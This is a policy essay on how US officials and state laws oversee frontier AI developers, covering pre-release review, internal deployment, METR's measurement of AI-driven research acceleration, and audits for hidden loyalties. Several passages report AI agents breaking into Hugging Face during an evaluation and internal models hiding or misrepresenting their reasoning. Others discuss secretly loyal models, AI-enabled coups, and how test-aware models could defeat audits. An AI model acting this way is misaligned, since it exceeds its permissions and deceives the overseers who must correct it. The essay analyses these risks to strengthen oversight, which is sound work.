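On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its two main parts direct agencies to improve their own cybersecurity and set up a voluntary process for developers of the most advanced models (Duque, 2026, *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*). The process lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its release. According to an opinion piece in the American Courant, the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

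Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, one of the two models. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality may therefore have to withdraw a model from everyone.

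Anthropic could offer both models again from 1 July, after 19 days. If a model stays at the frontier for four months, 19 days is about a sixth of that time.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August, the administration reportedly completed the framework for the voluntary process but didn't publish it (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Three months later, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

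The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice. A voluntary process can work like a compulsory one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer loses $100 million in sales if it waits 30 days for the government's review. If refusing the review raises the chance of a forced withdrawal by 20 percentage points, and a withdrawal costs $600 million, then refusing has an expected cost of $120 million. Because that is more than the cost of waiting, the developer will volunteer without an order from officials.

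An official licensing system would probably need a new statute, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress for rules of major economic and political importance. The informal system avoids the need for a statute, along with the criteria, deadlines and rights of appeal that Congress might have included in one.

The government has good reasons to test models early. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Officials may also have reason to keep the tests secret, since they may not want to reveal which attacks they test for. Stratfor warns that the new limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones, but a delay may be justified if it prevents a serious cyberattack. A bigger problem is that without published criteria, outsiders can't check how officials decide or whether they apply the same test to every company. The June order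 hit a company that was suing the government, though officials may have had a sound security reason, and OpenAI faced limits too.

### How oversight strengthens the overseer

To oversee AI developers, officials need early access to models and the power to stop dangerous ones, but they can also use both for other purposes. An intelligence agency with 30 days of exclusive access to a model that is good at finding software flaws could collect flaws for its own hacking before anyone else could fix them. An administration that can delay a release can also favour companies that support it.

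The risk grows when the overseer is also a customer. Suppose the Pentagon wants a developer to drop a limit on surveillance while the developer has a new model waiting for government review. The developer could feel pressure to agree even if nobody threatens it, because it knows how much money each week of delay costs. Antitrust authorities worry about dominant companies having similar leverage.

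Without supervision, the companies alone would decide how much danger to expose everyone else to. Amodei himself has proposed letting the government block models that fail safety tests. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress cannot give that power to a federal regulator independent of the president, so it has to limit the power in other ways.

### Rules that limit the overseer

Precise criteria in a statute are one such limit. In the Anthropic cases, much depended on whether Congress had written "an adversary" or "any person". A narrow definition prevents more abuse, but may miss a danger that legislators didn't foresee. A law on frontier models could let the government delay a release only if the model showed a listed capability, such as substantial help with biological weapons. The government then couldn't use a developer's refusal to serve the military as a reason for delay.

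Published reasons let outsiders compare what officials say with what they do. Lin could compare Michael's memo with the rest of the government's record, which was public, and with his "very close" email, which Anthropic had submitted. For a frontier model, an agency could keep its test questions secret and still publish how long it delayed the model and which criterion the model met. But officials required to publish their reasons can learn to leave out the damaging ones. If Michael had not mentioned the press in his memo, retaliation would have been harder to prove.

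Judicial review can be fast. Lin suspended the measures in her case 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused a similar request on 8 April because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges have good reason to defer on military questions, but when they do and the definition is also broad, they have little left to review. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual rules for suing agencies. A developer that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model may not want to sue at all.

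Section 3252 also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress which milder measures it considered and why they weren't reasonably available. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without this explanation, and Congress didn't ask for more. But Lin cited the omission as one reason the designation was unlawful. A reporting duty can therefore help even when legislators ignore the reports, as long as a court can enforce it.

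Dividing the work among several overseers helps only if they can disagree. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Other agencies began to drop Claude within hours of Trump's post, and State Department staff cited the president's wishes as their reason. Courts, Congress and state governments don't take orders from the president, and some states now require safety disclosures from developers.

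Adding overseers also slows decisions, which could be dangerous if a model posed an immediate threat. A law could let the executive block a release at once, but only for a short time unless a judge extended the block. Under a 14-day limit, the Commerce Department would have needed a judge's approval to keep Anthropic's models off the market for the last five days.

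## Models kept inside the company: what outsiders can see

The US government starts reviewing a new model when its developer plans to release it. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff, which is called internal deployment, has nothing to submit, but it can still use the model to write software, plan its business and build the next model. Internal deployment is the hardest case for antitrust and oversight because outsiders may not know that the model exists.

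Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Outsiders sometimes see what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

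Holding back a dangerous model may well be responsible, but it leaves the model's benefits to one company. Some suggest that developers could keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them, for example in science or business software. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Why antitrust has little to examine

Antitrust cases start with something a company does in a market, such as Google signing contracts, Nvidia announcing a purchase, or Meta changing the terms of a service that other companies used. A developer that uses its model only internally takes no such action. Nobody buys the model, so an authority has no market share to calculate. The developer hasn't bought a competitor or made an agreement with one, and American law rarely requires a company to sell its best technology to its rivals.

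Antitrust could apply once the developer sells what the model helped to make. But if the developer used a secret model to write cheaper and better accounting software than anyone else's, and won 80 percent of the market, it would have won those customers legally. An authority would also have to find anticompetitive conduct, such as exclusive contracts, and even if it banned those contracts, the developer would keep its model. Merger control may help less too, because a company that can build what it needs has less reason to buy other companies.

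### How an internal lead could turn into power

The worry about internal models depends on several steps, starting with the intelligence feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the leading company pulls further ahead.

Suppose a rival is three months behind, and the leader starts making two years' worth of progress every year. If the rival continues at the old pace, it will be 15 months behind after a year (3 + 24 − 12, in months of progress at the old pace). If the rival speeds up to 1.8 years' worth of progress a year, the gap will grow only to 5.4 months. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether rivals get a similar boost, and a rival that can use only public models will probably get a smaller boost.

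As models take over the research, the developer needs fewer employees, and employees are the people most likely to notice abuse. Suppose an executive secretly misuses a model, and each employee who sees it has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If 200 employees see it, the chance of at least one report is 98 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If ten see it, the chance is 18 percent. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a smaller staff still means fewer potential witnesses.

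*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that a very small group, perhaps one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Political and military leaders could replace the people they depend on with AI systems loyal only to them. Heads of AI projects could build systems that have secret loyalties but appear neutral to everyone else. A few senior people in a company or government could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as strategy and persuasion. The danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of the others and a few people control it.

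Anthropic's ownership shows how few people can control an AI developer. According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so the other shareholders can't outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If AI reduced the number of employees, the founders would need to persuade fewer people to overrule it.

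Rivals may still catch up. Open-weight models trail the best public models by only a few months, although they must trail unreleased ones by more. Gains may also level off, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and will find the easiest improvements first.

A third objection is that an executive trying to gain power couldn't rely on help from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. People who know the most advanced internal models told Mills that some of these models hide their reasoning or misrepresent it. A cautious executive wouldn't rely entirely on such a system, but a reckless one might, and would thereby replace the people who could have kept it under control.

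### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on the first step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

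METR measured progress with an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. It found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

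METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could differ.

Outsiders could hardly have measured this acceleration themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming harder to measure on the skills that matter for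 AI research.

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company would also want to hide such information from competitors.

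### Why doubling progress takes more than double the research

Anthropic's definition of doubled progress suggests how much faster its researchers must be working. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the computing power used for training triples in a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, so a model's "effective" computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, a factor of 81 (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, better methods have to make each unit 27 times as useful (81 / 3), a gain that used to take three years.

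*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of two to three times for this speed-up in methods. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' work. Doubling the pace then takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times. Because each discovery also makes the next one harder, Cotra estimates that the speed-up takes roughly ten times as much work, but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

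An estimate from July is much lower. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR (2026) calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, one standard economic model implies that their total output grew by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate counts only the gains from coding and assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as an older line, which is doubtful because AI may write longer programs.

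### How the news became public

Anthropic meets its policy's threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of progress that is plausibly due largely to automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible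 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

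Zinner also traces how Anthropic's account changed in the filings for its public share offering. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not by its current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

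This disclosure came through securities law, which requires companies to warn investors about important risks. A developer that raises money privately doesn't have to publish such a filing. Investors may also see faster research mainly as good news. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's first filing presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan.

Meeting the threshold has limited consequences, because the policy is voluntary. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. It also plans to publish its progress, subject to outside review. According to the policy, developers at this stage will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use. But this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit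 to following such recommendations unilaterally.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

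For a frontier developer, $1 million is a small sum. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, or $1 million every hour and a few minutes.

SB 53 would have revealed little about the acceleration. The framework shows how a company plans to assess risk but not what it finds. The regular summaries might have mentioned faster research, but the law exempts them from public records requests. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Neither faster research nor a growing concentration of power is such an incident. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company whose figure is 1.97 can truthfully say that the figure is below two.

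Whistleblowers might have revealed more. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But an engineer on another team has less protection, and an employee who only thought the August report was too reassuring might not qualify. If AI takes over risk assessment as well, the law will cover fewer employees.

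New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. They must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The act has no whistleblower protections, so employees in New York must rely on general labour law. Faster reporting is useful after a break-in or a loss of control, but a gradual acceleration may never include a specific incident that triggers the 72-hour deadline.

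Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect on the same day, is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor with access to both versions of Anthropic's August report could have noticed the difference, as METR did. The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors check that published figures give a fair picture or only that a company has followed its own framework.

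| Law | In force from | Most relevant duty | What it would have shown about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Perhaps something to state officials, nothing to the public |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Probably nothing, since there was no incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Possibly the gap between the private and public reports, but up to a year late |

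A simple addition would be to require large developers to report the pace of their research. Every few months, they could tell a state office how fast their best internal model was improving, how much of the research AI was doing, and how far that model was ahead of their best public one. The office could publish ranges rather than exact figures. But developers would choose their own tests unless the law specified them, and published figures might encourage rivals to race. Duties that apply only on release, such as California's requirement to publish a report with each new model, give developers a small additional reason not to release a model.

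### Outside evaluators in the company

METR's work suggests that outsiders can learn a lot in 11 weeks inside a company. METR found, and said publicly, that the August report understated the acceleration, which no regulator had done. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this. But Anthropic had invited METR and could redact its findings. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful.

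A law could give evaluators the right to work permanently inside the company, with access to unreleased models and logs of how staff use them. The evaluators could give a public authority an unredacted report and publish a shorter one. The company could still remove technical secrets from the public version, but the authority could judge whether it had removed too much. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand METR's full report now, by subpoena if necessary.

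The main danger is leaked secrets. An evaluator who learns how one developer doubled its pace could take that knowledge to a competitor or a foreign government, which could speed up the race that oversight is meant to slow. Limits on where evaluators can work afterward and secure rooms for the most sensitive data would reduce this risk. A small team could also miss serious abuse and still reassure the public. METR was measuring the pace of research and was not looking for executives who misused models.

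### Strong models for legislatures and auditors

Officials are at a disadvantage when the developer they oversee has a much better model than they do. A company could use its internal model to draft legal arguments, predict what investigators would ask and analyse thousands of documents overnight, while a legislative committee did the same work with a handful of staff and an older public model. Forethought recommends that AI projects share their frontier systems with several stakeholders, so that no small group has sole use of them.

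Legislatures, courts and auditors could use the strongest models on secure servers without receiving copies. An auditor could then use a model to search a developer's logs, which would take people years to read, for unusual use by senior staff. Opposition parties would need the same access as the governing majority, or the majority could use the model to outmanoeuvre them.

Each additional user makes theft or misuse more likely, and some internal models may be too dangerous for wide use. A developer could instead give overseers a version without its most dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that is still good at reading documents and checking calculations. Access also makes overseers dependent on the developer. If the legislature's only adviser is a model from the company it oversees, its advice may favour that company, as in Hadshar's story about Apex AI. Forethought recommends that governments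 buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would help here too, because overseers could compare answers from different companies' models.

### Checking models for hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty behaves normally until it has a chance to help a particular person or group, perhaps years after a ministry or army has installed it. This could undermine every other check, because the models people use to supervise the developer might have the same loyalty.

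Auditors could look for a hidden loyalty by examining the training data and the records of who changed it, testing whether the model treats the same improper request differently when it comes from the chief executive, and studying the model's internal workings. One team could test how reliable these methods are by giving a model a harmless hidden loyalty and asking another team to find it. Anthropic plans to have AI search its logs for training data or processes that conflict with the principles it has published for Claude, and to test its auditing methods against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

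A clean result would be weak evidence if the model could recognise a test. Training records are harder to fake if outsiders collect them during training, which is another argument for permanent evaluators. The problem also grows as models help to build their successors, since a loyalty in one generation could influence the next without further human action. Auditors would then have to check both the finished model and the models that helped build it.

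Wrongly certifying a model as free of hidden loyalties could do more harm than not certifying it, because a government might then trust the model with tasks that it would otherwise have left to people. Auditors would also learn which loyalties their tests miss, and that knowledge would help anyone who wanted to hide one. If a single government agency ran the audits, its leaders could pressure developers to make models loyal to the leaders themselves, then certify those models. Using several auditors who answer to different institutions would make this harder to hide.
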